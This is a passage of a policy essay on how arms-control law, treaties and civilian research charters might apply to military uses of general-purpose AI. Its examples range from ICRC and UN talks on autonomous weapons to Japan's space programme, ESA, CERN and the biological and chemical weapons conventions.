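For weapons, the ICRC looks at what the user can know in advance. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that the user therefore can't determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where.

The ICRC seeks to ban only two kinds of such weapons, Al-Monitor (2026) reports: those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict, and those that directly target people. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) raised the concern that the second kind could attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces would start using these weapons.

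The campaign group Article 36 draws the line earlier. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. In the air force example, this would rule out the strike list even though an officer approves every target. It might also rule out the ranking, depending on whether the air force treats it as a list of possible targets. Under the proposal, nobody would have to judge whether each approval was careful enough, but armed forces would also lose any help the software gives in protecting civilians.

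Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few opposing countries, including the United States and Russia, could block negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

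The states instead told a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is closer to the ICRC's view.

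Many states support binding rules on autonomous weapons, but that support may be less firm than it looks. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban. JURIST describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to negotiating" an instrument, which is a weaker commitment.

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect most military uses of general-purpose models. The UN's guidance defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so a system that needs an officer to approve its strike list falls outside the definition. States discuss other military AI separately, and held informal exchanges on it in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch prepared its recommendations for those exchanges.

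The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever the supplier is. This exclusion covers army payroll as well as weapons and intelligence, so the act does not separate support uses from weapons uses.

The word "exclusively" means that the act still applies to a general-purpose AI system that a company sells to both hospitals and air forces, because the system also has a civilian purpose. But the act does not restrict what the air force does with it. A European supplier that wants an air force to use its model for maintenance reports but not for strike lists would have to put that limit in the contract and rely on the air force's own procedures to enforce it.

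## Whether a civilian charter changes what a programme builds

Contracts, filters and targeting procedures apply to a model that already exists. A civilian charter aims for separation of direction and takes effect earlier, while the people running a programme are still deciding what to build. The purpose argument should be strongest here, because the programme controls its own work even if it can't control what armed forces later do with the results.

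### How a purpose reaches the product

A charter is only a sentence in a legal document until managers and staff act on it. In an AI programme they can do so in at least five ways:

- Managers buy data that suit the purpose. A health programme pays for scans and trial records, and a defence programme pays for radar signatures.
- Researchers test the skills they care about, then work on whatever scores badly.
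- The programme chooses its customers, whose complaints influence what the next version fixes.
- Some people will join a medical project but not a weapons project.
- A civilian laboratory can publish its methods, whereas a military one has to keep many of them secret.

Staff protests can change what a company builds. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let the contract expire. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

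A civilian charter matters less for a general-purpose model than for a specialised product. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was a byproduct of better coding, which hospitals want too, so a charter would hardly have prevented it. But a charter could affect whether a developer later buys radar data or tests its model on target lists. It should therefore have the most effect where the military product needs something the civilian one does not.

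Four publicly funded programmes can be used to check whether a civilian charter changes what a programme builds. The clauses in each charter restrict only that programme, unlike the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

| Programme | Civilian clause | How the rule has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's space programme, resolution of 1969 | "for peaceful purposes only" | Reinterpretation from 1985, then new laws in 2008 and 2012 |
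| European Space Agency, convention of 1975 | "for exclusively peaceful purposes" | Reinterpretation in 2003, then a defence mandate in 2025 |
| EU research funding, regulation of 2021 | "exclusive focus on civil applications" | A separate defence fund, then proposals to amend the rule |
| CERN, convention of 1953 | "no concern with work for military requirements" | No change |

### Japan's deliberately modest satellites

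Japan provides the clearest evidence that a stated purpose can change a design. Its parliament unanimously adopted the 1969 resolution on the peaceful use of space when the country set up a space agency. Most governments understood "peaceful" in space law to mean non-aggressive, which permits military satellites for self-defence. Japanese governments took it to mean non-military, as the space lawyer Setsuko Aoki explains in *Challenges for Japan's Space Strategy* (2008). The armed forces could not even research their own satellites, according to ISDP's *The Evolution of Japan's Space Strategy*.

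Japan put its effort into science instead. In 1998 its non-military space budget was about 15% of America's and half of Europe's, but *Transformation of Japanese Space Policy* credits Japanese space science with a leading role.

Governments then loosened the rule without changing its wording. In 1985 the navy bought equipment to receive signals from a US Navy satellite. The government argued that the forces could use any type of satellite that civilians commonly used. In 1998, the year North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, the government reinterpreted the resolution again to allow intelligence satellites, according to NTI's *Japan's Space Law Revision*.

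The resolution still shaped the intelligence satellites that Japan launched from 2003. A civilian cabinet office ran them, and their images were no sharper than those anyone could buy from a commercial operator. Aoki judged them "almost of no use for true defense purposes". Japanese engineers could presumably have tried to build a sharper camera, but the government read the resolution as limiting the satellites to civilian standards.

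The pressure for change came from outside the space agency as well as from North Korea. Tansa's *Buying Policy* quotes a policy proposal that called the resolution an "obstacle" two years before parliament passed the Basic Space Act in 2008. The act still cites "the pacifist principles in the Constitution of Japan" (Japanese Law Translation, *Basic Space Act*, 2008). But it also directs the state to use space for national security, and governments have since interpreted "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive.

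The space agency, JAXA, kept its own civilian clause for another four years. In June 2012 parliament deleted it and gave the defence ministry partial control of the agency, SpaceNews reported. The armed forces set up a 20-person space squadron in 2020. Under a June 2026 law, the air force will become the Air and Space Self-Defense Force by March 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2026).

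Aoki thought the non-military rule was "doomed to be circumvented" because space technology serves both civilians and soldiers. This is the inevitability argument applied to satellites, and the outcome supports it. But the act came 39 years after the resolution, and until then the armed forces had no satellites designed for their needs.

Japan could keep its peaceful-purposes rule partly because its ally, the United States, used its own satellites to watch for missile launches on Japan's behalf. But Kazuto Suzuki, a political economist, told SpaceNews that the rule had hampered Japan's space development. Critics also complained that the programme pursued technology for its own sake and produced expensive satellites of little practical use.

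### How the European Space Agency redefined "peaceful"

The European Space Agency (ESA) has never amended its civilian clause. The space lawyer Sarah Madden told Parsonson, in *Europe in Space*, that ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years. By 2003 it had adopted the broader reading of the clause, under which "peaceful" means non-aggressive. Mazurelle (2021), an ESA security official, told an audience in *ESA Strategic Perspectives on Space Security* that the agency was therefore not "civil-only".

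By then ESA had been working with the European Defence Agency for ten years, on subjects including secure communications, drones and cyber defence. It had also designed Galileo, the European navigation system, which has an encrypted service for authorised government users. Mazurelle said ESA was already a security provider, and counted its rockets and weather satellites as part of that role.

Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) reports that ESA presented itself as purely civilian for its first 50 years and disavowed any connection with defence. Judging by Mazurelle's examples, ESA seems to have done security work under civilian headings for years before it began to ask openly for defence money in 2025.

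The request came in November 2025, when ministers approved €1.35 billion for European Resilience from Space, a programme of satellites for observation, navigation and communication. ESA (2025) called the mandate to serve "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change. A month earlier, Aschbacher, the agency's director general, had told a Brussels conference that no "new legal or international agreements are required" (*ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*). He promised defence users fresh images of a place in under 30 minutes and the first satellites as early as 2028.

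ESA had a clear reason to reinterpret its convention rather than amend it. An amendment needs the acceptance of every member state, so a single parliament could have blocked it, whereas a new programme can go ahead once enough governments agree to fund it.

ESA told Parsonson that the clause still prohibits "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace". This would presumably rule out a weapon built for a war of conquest. It does not rule out a satellite that photographs enemy airfields, even though the photographs can help an army prepare an attack as well as defend itself. In January 2026 the agency created a directorate to work in line with its members' "security and defence priorities", and said this complied with the convention (ESA's *Laurent Jaffart appointed Director of Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity* (2026)).

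Governments readily funded the new purpose, pledging €166.63 million for the observation part of the resilience programme when €100 million had been requested. They pledged just over €2.9 billion for human and robotic exploration, short of the €3.7 billion hoped for. Parsonson worries that defence will crowd out exploration. The figures don't prove that it already has, because exploration still got about €200 million more than in the previous three years, though Parsonson notes that this did not keep up with inflation.

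ESA's science programme did better, with increases of 3.5% a year above inflation. All members must contribute to science, roughly in proportion to national income, whereas each government decides how much to give to exploration. This obligation protected the most clearly civilian work when the word "peaceful" no longer did much to protect it.

### The civilian rule in EU research funding

The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. The regulation that created it requires most of the programme to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications", so projects with military aims cannot get grants from those parts.

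The rule allows researchers to work on technology that armies could also use, as long as the project itself aims at a civilian application. Policing counts as civilian. The previous programme, which had the same rule, funded ROBORDER, a project to patrol borders with drones and ground robots. An army would need to change such a system before using it in battle, but the basic work on navigation and detecting people would already be done.

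The EU also pays for military research, from a separate budget. The European Defence Fund started in 2021 with about €8 billion for seven years, a figure that Mazurelle listed beside the EU's space budgets. A civilian rule in one programme therefore determined which officials would choose the projects and what they would look for, not whether the EU funded military research.

The European Commission has since tried to loosen the rule. In January 2024 it set out three options: keep the rule, drop it in parts of the next programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use research. In April 2025 it proposed allowing the branch that funds start-ups to invest in companies with defence products. Three months later it proposed opening the next programme, for 2028 to 2034, to dual-use work.

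These are open proposals to change a legal text, unlike ESA's reinterpretation. One reason is that EU research programmes expire every seven years. Ministers and members of parliament must then write a new regulation anyway, and a civilian clause stays only if enough of them still want it.

The change could also mean that laboratories taking on defence-related projects have to hold back results or exclude some foreign colleagues. Supporters of looser rules can answer that the present division is wasteful, since two publicly funded teams may develop the same sensor, one for ambulances and one for armoured vehicles.

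### Why CERN is the weakest comparison

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the strictest clause and the best record. Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires the laboratory to have no concern with military work and to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Both requirements are still in force more than 70 years later.

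CERN's civilian clause kept weapons research out of the laboratory, but Britain and France, two of the founding members that funded it, went on to develop hydrogen bombs in their own laboratories. The clause also didn't stop armed forces from using CERN's inventions. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, and armed forces use it every day, including through the Pentagon's web portal GenAI.mil.

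CERN had little trouble keeping its promise to stay out of military work, because a defence ministry has almost no direct use for its main findings, such as the mass of the Higgs boson. The founders ensured this by limiting the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research on high-energy particles and leaving reactors and bombs to national programmes. CERN doesn't seem to have faced military pressure to relax its clause, whereas politicians did press Japan's space agency to relax its own. CERN's record is therefore weak evidence of how such a clause would hold up under pressure.

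CERN's promise to do civilian work is believable because its subject is harmless and it publishes its results, so outsiders can see that they concern particles. An AGI project can't choose a harmless subject, because its subject is general ability. If it published its weights, any army could download and retrain them, as Chinese researchers did with Llama. But keeping the weights secret would deprive outsiders of their best evidence that the work was civilian.

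### What a "CERN for AI" would copy

People who call for a "CERN for AI" mostly have CERN's shared budget and equipment in mind. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced plans for very large AI computing centres and compared the partnership behind them to CERN. The centres would let scientists and companies of all sizes develop very large models. Opening them this widely does not settle whether a defence company may use them.

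A project could also copy the military clause, which would probably have some effect. If Europe founded an AGI laboratory that had "no concern with work for military requirements", its managers could decline the Pentagon-style test data and mission briefings that American companies accepted in 2025. Nobody on the staff would work on making the model better at ranking targets.

But the clause would prohibit work *for* military requirements, and much of what armed forces want from AI also meets civilian requirements. An air force could buy a planning model built for hospitals without anyone breaking the clause.

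### An Intelsat for AGI

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose modelling an international AGI project on Intelsat. The United States and its partners founded this international organisation in 1964 to run communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the Manhattan Project and CERN are both poor models because AGI is a general-purpose technology whose main uses will probably be commercial, not military or scientific.

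Their claim about commercial use could be right without settling much about the military. A system might earn 95% of its income from businesses and still be the best war planner in the world. The claim is relevant to separation of direction, though, because if businesses bring in most of the money, their requirements will probably count most when developers decide what to improve.

Intelsat's civilian clause is a closer comparison for general-purpose AI than CERN's. Its founding agreement allowed it to offer specialised services "other than for military purposes". This kept Intelsat from building specialised military services, but the limit did not cover ordinary telephone and data circuits, which armed forces could lease like any other customer.

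An AGI project with a similar rule would refuse to build a targeting model but would sell its general model to anyone. Ordinary satellite telephone services lacked many features that armies wanted, such as resistance to jamming. A general AI model might leave fewer military needs unmet, since the Pentagon already makes wide use of ordinary commercial models.

### The Genesis Mission

A civilian department leads the American government's largest AI science programme, but no clause limits the programme to civilian uses. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an order that puts the Department of Energy in charge (White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025)). The department also runs Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

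The Genesis Mission order does not mention weapons or rule out military use. It lists stronger national security among the mission's goals, along with faster scientific discovery and "energy dominance". It calls the shared computing system the American Science and Security Platform and includes "national security sites" among the resources the mission will combine. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) concluded that the order tightens the links between science and security.

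In its launch statement for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy (2025) named national security as one of three aims, and it has described that aim as including the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile. Weapons work therefore falls within the mission's stated aims without any reinterpretation of its charter.

The order may still steer much of the early work toward civilian problems. It required the energy secretary to propose at least 20 challenges for the platform and named six fields to cover, including critical materials, biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum science. A team that has to produce a better battery material will collect data on materials and test its model on them. A civilian charter would also work by shaping the data a team collects and the tests it runs, but through a clause rather than a list of tasks.

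However, other agencies may propose additions to the list, and participants are to use the platform in line with "their respective missions". If the Department of Defense takes part, it would therefore use the platform for a military mission. Hegseth has already promised the armed forces access to it.

Some of the six fields also have military uses that no list of tasks could remove, and fusion is the clearest example. Researchers at Livermore's National Ignition Facility fire lasers at small capsules of hydrogen, partly to study fusion energy and partly to understand nuclear weapons without testing them. An AI model that simulates those experiments well helps with both aims, whichever one it was funded for.

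Under a strict civilian clause, the department might have had to keep weapons data off the platform and run a second platform for the stockpile, much as the EU keeps two research budgets. Engineers on the civilian platform would then never see how well their models did on weapons problems, and would have no reason to improve them for that purpose. The weapons laboratories could still take a finished civilian model and train it further on their own secret data.

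That last step is the main difference between an AGI programme and Japan's space programme. The armed forces could not fit a sharper camera to a satellite in orbit, so a design decision made for civilian reasons limited them for as long as the satellite flew. A ministry that obtains a model can change it within months, so it loses little if the designers never considered military use.

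## What the biological and chemical weapons treaties show

Unlike a programme's charter, a treaty can bind every government that joins, including its defence ministry. The closest precedents are the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which ban weapons but not the sciences behind them. Vaccine laboratories still grow dangerous bacteria and factories make poisonous gases by the tonne, although nearly every state has promised never to turn them into weapons.

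### A ban on purposes

A list of forbidden substances would not have been enough. German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, according to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, but waterworks need chlorine to make water safe to drink. A list would also miss poisons that nobody has invented yet. Both treaties therefore use the general purpose criterion, which bans an agent or activity according to what it is for. (The name has nothing to do with general-purpose AI models.)

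UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, quotes Article I, which bars states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs or toxins of a type or amount that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban applies whatever the agent's origin, so it covers a virus designed with AI as well as one found in nature. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

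The Chemical Weapons Convention begins by treating everything toxic as suspect. Under Article II, which the OPCW (the organisation that enforces the treaty) publishes in full, all toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The type and quantity must also fit the stated purpose. The treaty permits:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
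- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an army burn a poisonous rocket fuel, because the army is using it for thrust and not as a poison. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but *Information About the Convention*, from the Indian government's NACWC, notes that using it as a method of warfare is prohibited. The treaty therefore allows armed forces to use chemistry, but prohibits everyone, including soldiers, from using it to poison an enemy.

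**Example – Pen ink and mustard agent**

PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* gives the example of thiodiglycol, an ingredient in pen ink that a weapons maker can also use to make mustard agent. The amounts below are invented.

| What a factory holds | Lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, all of it for ink | Yes | The purpose is peaceful and the amount fits |
| 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, to make mustard agent | No | The purpose is banned |
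| 200 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but ink sales that use up only 20 | Not without a good explanation | The amount does not fit the stated purpose |
| 20 tonnes of finished mustard agent, "for ink" | No | The type does not fit, since no ink needs it |

Inspectors cannot observe intent directly, so they infer it from the type and quantity of material. This works fairly well for chemicals, because a poison gas attack on an army takes tonnes of gas, which a factory has to make. It works less well for germs, because a defence laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine and could grow a much larger stock from it within weeks.

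The chemical treaty also promotes the science it regulates. Article XI encourages free trade in chemicals and open exchange of knowledge for permitted purposes, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains.

### How the two treaties are enforced

The two treaties have much the same rule but very different means of enforcing it:

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
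|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Yearly information exchange, which many states skip | Compulsory, starting within 30 days of joining |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits to declared sites, plus inspections on another state's demand |
| Lists of agents | None | Three schedules |
| Permanent body | A support unit with a handful of staff | The OPCW, with several hundred staff |
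| Destruction of stocks | Each state was to destroy its own, unchecked | Inspectors watched, and the last declared stocks went in 2023 |

The schedules determine how closely inspectors monitor a chemical, not whether it is banned. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both used as weapons in the First World War, are on Schedule 3, which can include chemicals that industry produces in large quantities (OPCW, *Guide to Schedules*, 2018). Chlorine is not on any schedule (OPCW, *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*), but it counts as a chemical weapon when someone uses it as one.

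The destruction of declared chemical weapons stockpiles was a large success. Eight states declared a total of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles, a rocket filled with sarin, at a depot in Kentucky in July 2023. Inspectors could count the shells and drums, watch workers destroy them and compare the total with what each state had declared.

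The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections have a less impressive record. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect a site in another member's territory at short notice, but no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

### Talks on the biological treaty in 2026

Governments tried in the 1990s to add inspections to the biological treaty. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats but might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

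In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to try again to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus and must send its recommendations to a conference in 2027. Most delegations broadly supported the draft report at the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by an independent observer. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned whether verification should be "legally-binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a disagreement over exports between states that want easier access to materials and know-how for peaceful work and states that want to keep their right to refuse it.

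By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. The talks had made less progress than this implies, because the remaining 6.5% contains the hardest questions and no part binds anyone until the whole report passes. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports an Italian ambassador's warning that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

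The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree that week (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He said the treaty still lacks, among other things, a permanent body to assess new science and any way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

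More than fifty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, its members are still deciding how to discuss verification. Even full agreement in their current talks would not establish inspections. It would create a science panel, a scheme for international cooperation and another working group to discuss verification. In a UN transcript, a facilitator bases that group's agenda on Article I, starting with prohibited activities, then covering agents and their quantities, and then equipment.

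### How states broke the rules

The Soviet Union committed the worst known breach of either treaty. It signed the biological treaty in 1972 and was one of its three official custodians. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation that developed weapons. By some estimates, the whole Soviet programme employed as many as 60,000 people at its peak. It worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

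The rule clearly prohibited stockpiling tonnes of weaponised anthrax, but violations were hard to detect because fermenters for weapons look like fermenters for vaccines, and no inspector had the right to enter and ask questions. Concealment on this scale is the strongest reason to doubt that a promise about AI would hold without verification, because a data centre's purpose is even harder to identify than a fermentation plant's.

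Syria broke the chemical weapons treaty despite the treaty's inspectors. It joined within weeks of a sarin attack in August 2013 on Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus, which killed about 280 people by a French estimate and more than 1,400 by an American one. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up. But in April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a year later chlorine killed 43 in Douma. OPCW and UN investigators blamed Syrian government forces for both attacks. Syria and Russia denied the accusation.

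The chlorine attacks in Syria show why the treaty needs a purpose rule. No one could take away all of the country's chlorine. A course unit by the EUNPDC, an EU network on non-proliferation, notes that such gases are usually no longer considered useful weapons but re-emerged in the Syrian war. When people asked whether chlorine counted as a chemical weapon, The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* answered yes, because someone had released it to harm people.

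Punishing Syria for gassing civilians was much harder than establishing that it had done so. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that had named those responsible. In 2021 the OPCW's members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

In March 2018 someone put a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal, his daughter and a police officer fell seriously ill. Months later a local man found a perfume bottle containing the poison, which killed his partner, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with another agent of the same family.

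The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list Novichoks when one was used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. The treaty's members added several in a change that took effect in June 2020, but the variant used to poison Alexei Navalny two months later was still not listed. Both poisonings were illegal anyway under the treaty's purpose rule, which shows that such a rule can cover new agents without being updated. The inspection system was of little help because it covers factories that handle chemicals by the tonne, and the Salisbury poison was carried in a perfume bottle, which holds only a few grams.

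### Why states gave these weapons up

Most governments have kept to both treaties, including many that no inspector could have caught. They had reasons that went beyond the law.

Military planners doubted the value of biological and chemical weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, die in sunlight and may drift back over the army that released them. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead, and troops soon had masks. Not everyone shared these doubts. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a cloud of germs could cover a very large area, and Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons worth an enormous effort.

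The strongest powers also had substitutes for the weapons they gave up. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty banned them, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons were cheap enough for a poor country to build, so the United States stood to gain from making them unacceptable. Nixon kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation, and the chemical ban took another 24 years.

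Nixon's decision to give up the US biological weapons programme without waiting for Soviet inspections made the treaty much easier to negotiate. The United States could tolerate being deceived about Soviet compliance, and the Soviet Union did deceive it.

Moral revulsion also helped the treaties. States had banned the use of both kinds of weapon in 1925, and most people find deliberate infection or gassing repulsive even by the standards of war. A general who asked for such weapons therefore risked disapproval, and politicians could easily refuse the request.

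Few of these reasons hold for general AI. Armed forces want it for planning, intelligence and cyber operations, and the Pentagon has ordered its services to become "AI-first", so it is hard to imagine the United States renouncing it. A state that gave it up could still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, but these would do little against a rival that uses AI to read its messages and break into its networks faster. People feel revulsion at particular uses, above all machines that decide whom to kill, but hardly anyone feels it about software that orders spare parts. This is why UN talks concentrate on autonomous weapons.

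The old reasons still apply to a few narrow uses. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since a country with missiles that can survive an attack gains little by letting software launch them. Their statement resembles the purpose rule because it restricts a use and not the models themselves, and it includes no inspections.

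### Why some technologies resist arms control

In their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, a treaty needs closer inspection to catch cheats. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, an inspector checking one weapon may learn secrets about many others. When military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread, states need more inspection but can tolerate less of it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

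They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970. Treaties were easiest here | 16 cases, such as warships. Many treaties relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, such as nuclear material. Some treaties used intrusive inspections | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones. Almost no treaties |

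Satellites illustrate the dead zone. In the 1960s they had few uses, and the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s both sides depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. US officials concluded that a ban would need inspections that would reveal too much.

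Enrichment plants can also use the same equipment to make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. But states let inspectors in, because they learn very little there about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Chemicals fall between these cases. Civilian and military production look alike, and industry uses chemicals widely, but only a few specialised units held the weapons. Inspectors therefore threatened company secrets more than military ones, and chemical firms pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. They found only one agreement there, the biological treaty, and they treat its lack of verification as confirming the theory.

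The classification of biology is debatable, since germ weapons also had few military roles. Part of the difference between the two treaties may come from the quantity of material needed. A germ programme can start from samples in a freezer, which are easier to hide than the factory and many drums of chemicals that a chemical arsenal requires.

Both problems are severe for general AI. The same model can summarise engine logs and rank targets, so an inspector would have to read the requests to learn what it was being used for. Those requests would reveal military plans and intelligence sources and, on a commercial service, customers' secrets. Signed reports from chips would protect these secrets but would not show what anyone was using the model for.

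Vaynman and Volpe concluded in 2023 that efforts to control military AI would face "insurmountable challenges". In their later chapter they are less pessimistic and argue that policy can redraw the boundary. One weakness of the theory is that armed forces use a technology in many missions because it is valuable, so states may refuse to limit it simply because they want it. The anti-satellite talks are the best answer to this objection, since both sides saw benefits in a ban but could not find a way to verify it. However, there are only five cases in the dead zone, and the theory leaves out politics, which can change faster than technology.

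### Where civilian and military AI become hard to tell apart

Military and civilian uses may be easier to tell apart at some points in a model's life than at others. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), which Hickey wrote while working at OpenAI, looks for the points at which an outsider could still distinguish them.

The search for a way to tell civilian from military work begins with a model's inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. All three are useful for nearly everything. For example, the same cluster of chips can simulate the climate or a war. Hickey still thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling the two apart at this stage. Similarly, the Centre for Future Generations says large clusters of chips are easier to trace than software because they are physical.

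But counting chips can't reveal a military purpose the way counting drums of chemicals can. An ink maker needs only a limited amount of thiodiglycol, so it would have to explain a stock of 200 tonnes. The largest civilian AI companies can plausibly use every chip they can buy, so a huge cluster is not evidence of a military purpose. A count could support a limit on the total size of AI programmes, but that would restrict civilian work just as much as military work.

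Civilian and military uses become even harder to separate after training. Hickey's examples include a medical model that could sort battlefield casualties and a customer-service model that could help analyse intelligence. More general models are easier to convert. Converting a chemical plant to make weapons may take new equipment and weeks of work that a satellite or an inspector might detect, whereas a user can switch a general-purpose model from one job to another by typing a different request.

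Differences can reappear once someone builds the model into a product and deploys it. Connecting it to a drone or a command centre takes hardware, testing and time. A company's choice of partners and its rules for users also give outsiders some idea of what it intends. In principle, another state can observe more at this stage than during training, though classified contracts hide much of it.

Hickey also suggests that models could help inspectors search large amounts of data for signs of military activity. The same models make false information easier to produce, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be greater.

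One of Hickey's proposals is to limit particular weapon platforms, with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as the precedent. That treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, so inspectors did not have to determine what each missile was for. Governments could limit AI-guided missiles in the same way, without inspecting their software. The approach would be less useful for small drones, which look much like civilian ones, and useless for cyber operations, which have no platform to count.

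### What a treaty on general AI could copy

The purpose rule would transfer best to AI. States could agree never to use AI for certain ends, such as launching nuclear weapons or attacking hospitals' computer networks, whatever model they use. Like the chemical treaty, such an agreement would not need a list that goes out of date, and it would still allow uses in medicine, science and most business. But it would also allow most military uses. A ban on all military use would go much further than the chemical treaty, which still lets armies buy rocket fuel.

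A government that uses a general-purpose model to design a nerve agent for war already breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, just as it would if its chemists had worked without AI. The model itself would probably remain lawful, because the treaty's clause on equipment covers only items "specifically designed" for use with chemical munitions.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing a dead zone should regulate behavior and watch for its effects, even though they could then respond only after the damage. Chemical weapons suit this approach because sarin leaves traces in blood and soil that laboratories can identify weeks later. Many uses of AI leave no such evidence. A bomb makes the same crater whether an officer or a model selected the target, and the force that dropped it holds the logs that would show which. A treaty banning a harmful act, such as shutting down a civilian power grid,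 would therefore be easier to enforce than one banning the use of AI to do it.

AI has no equivalent of a chemical weapons stockpile. Inspectors could watch the destruction of 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and a state that wanted them back would have had to make them again. Destroying a model's weights in front of inspectors proves almost nothing, because someone could have copied the file beforehand.

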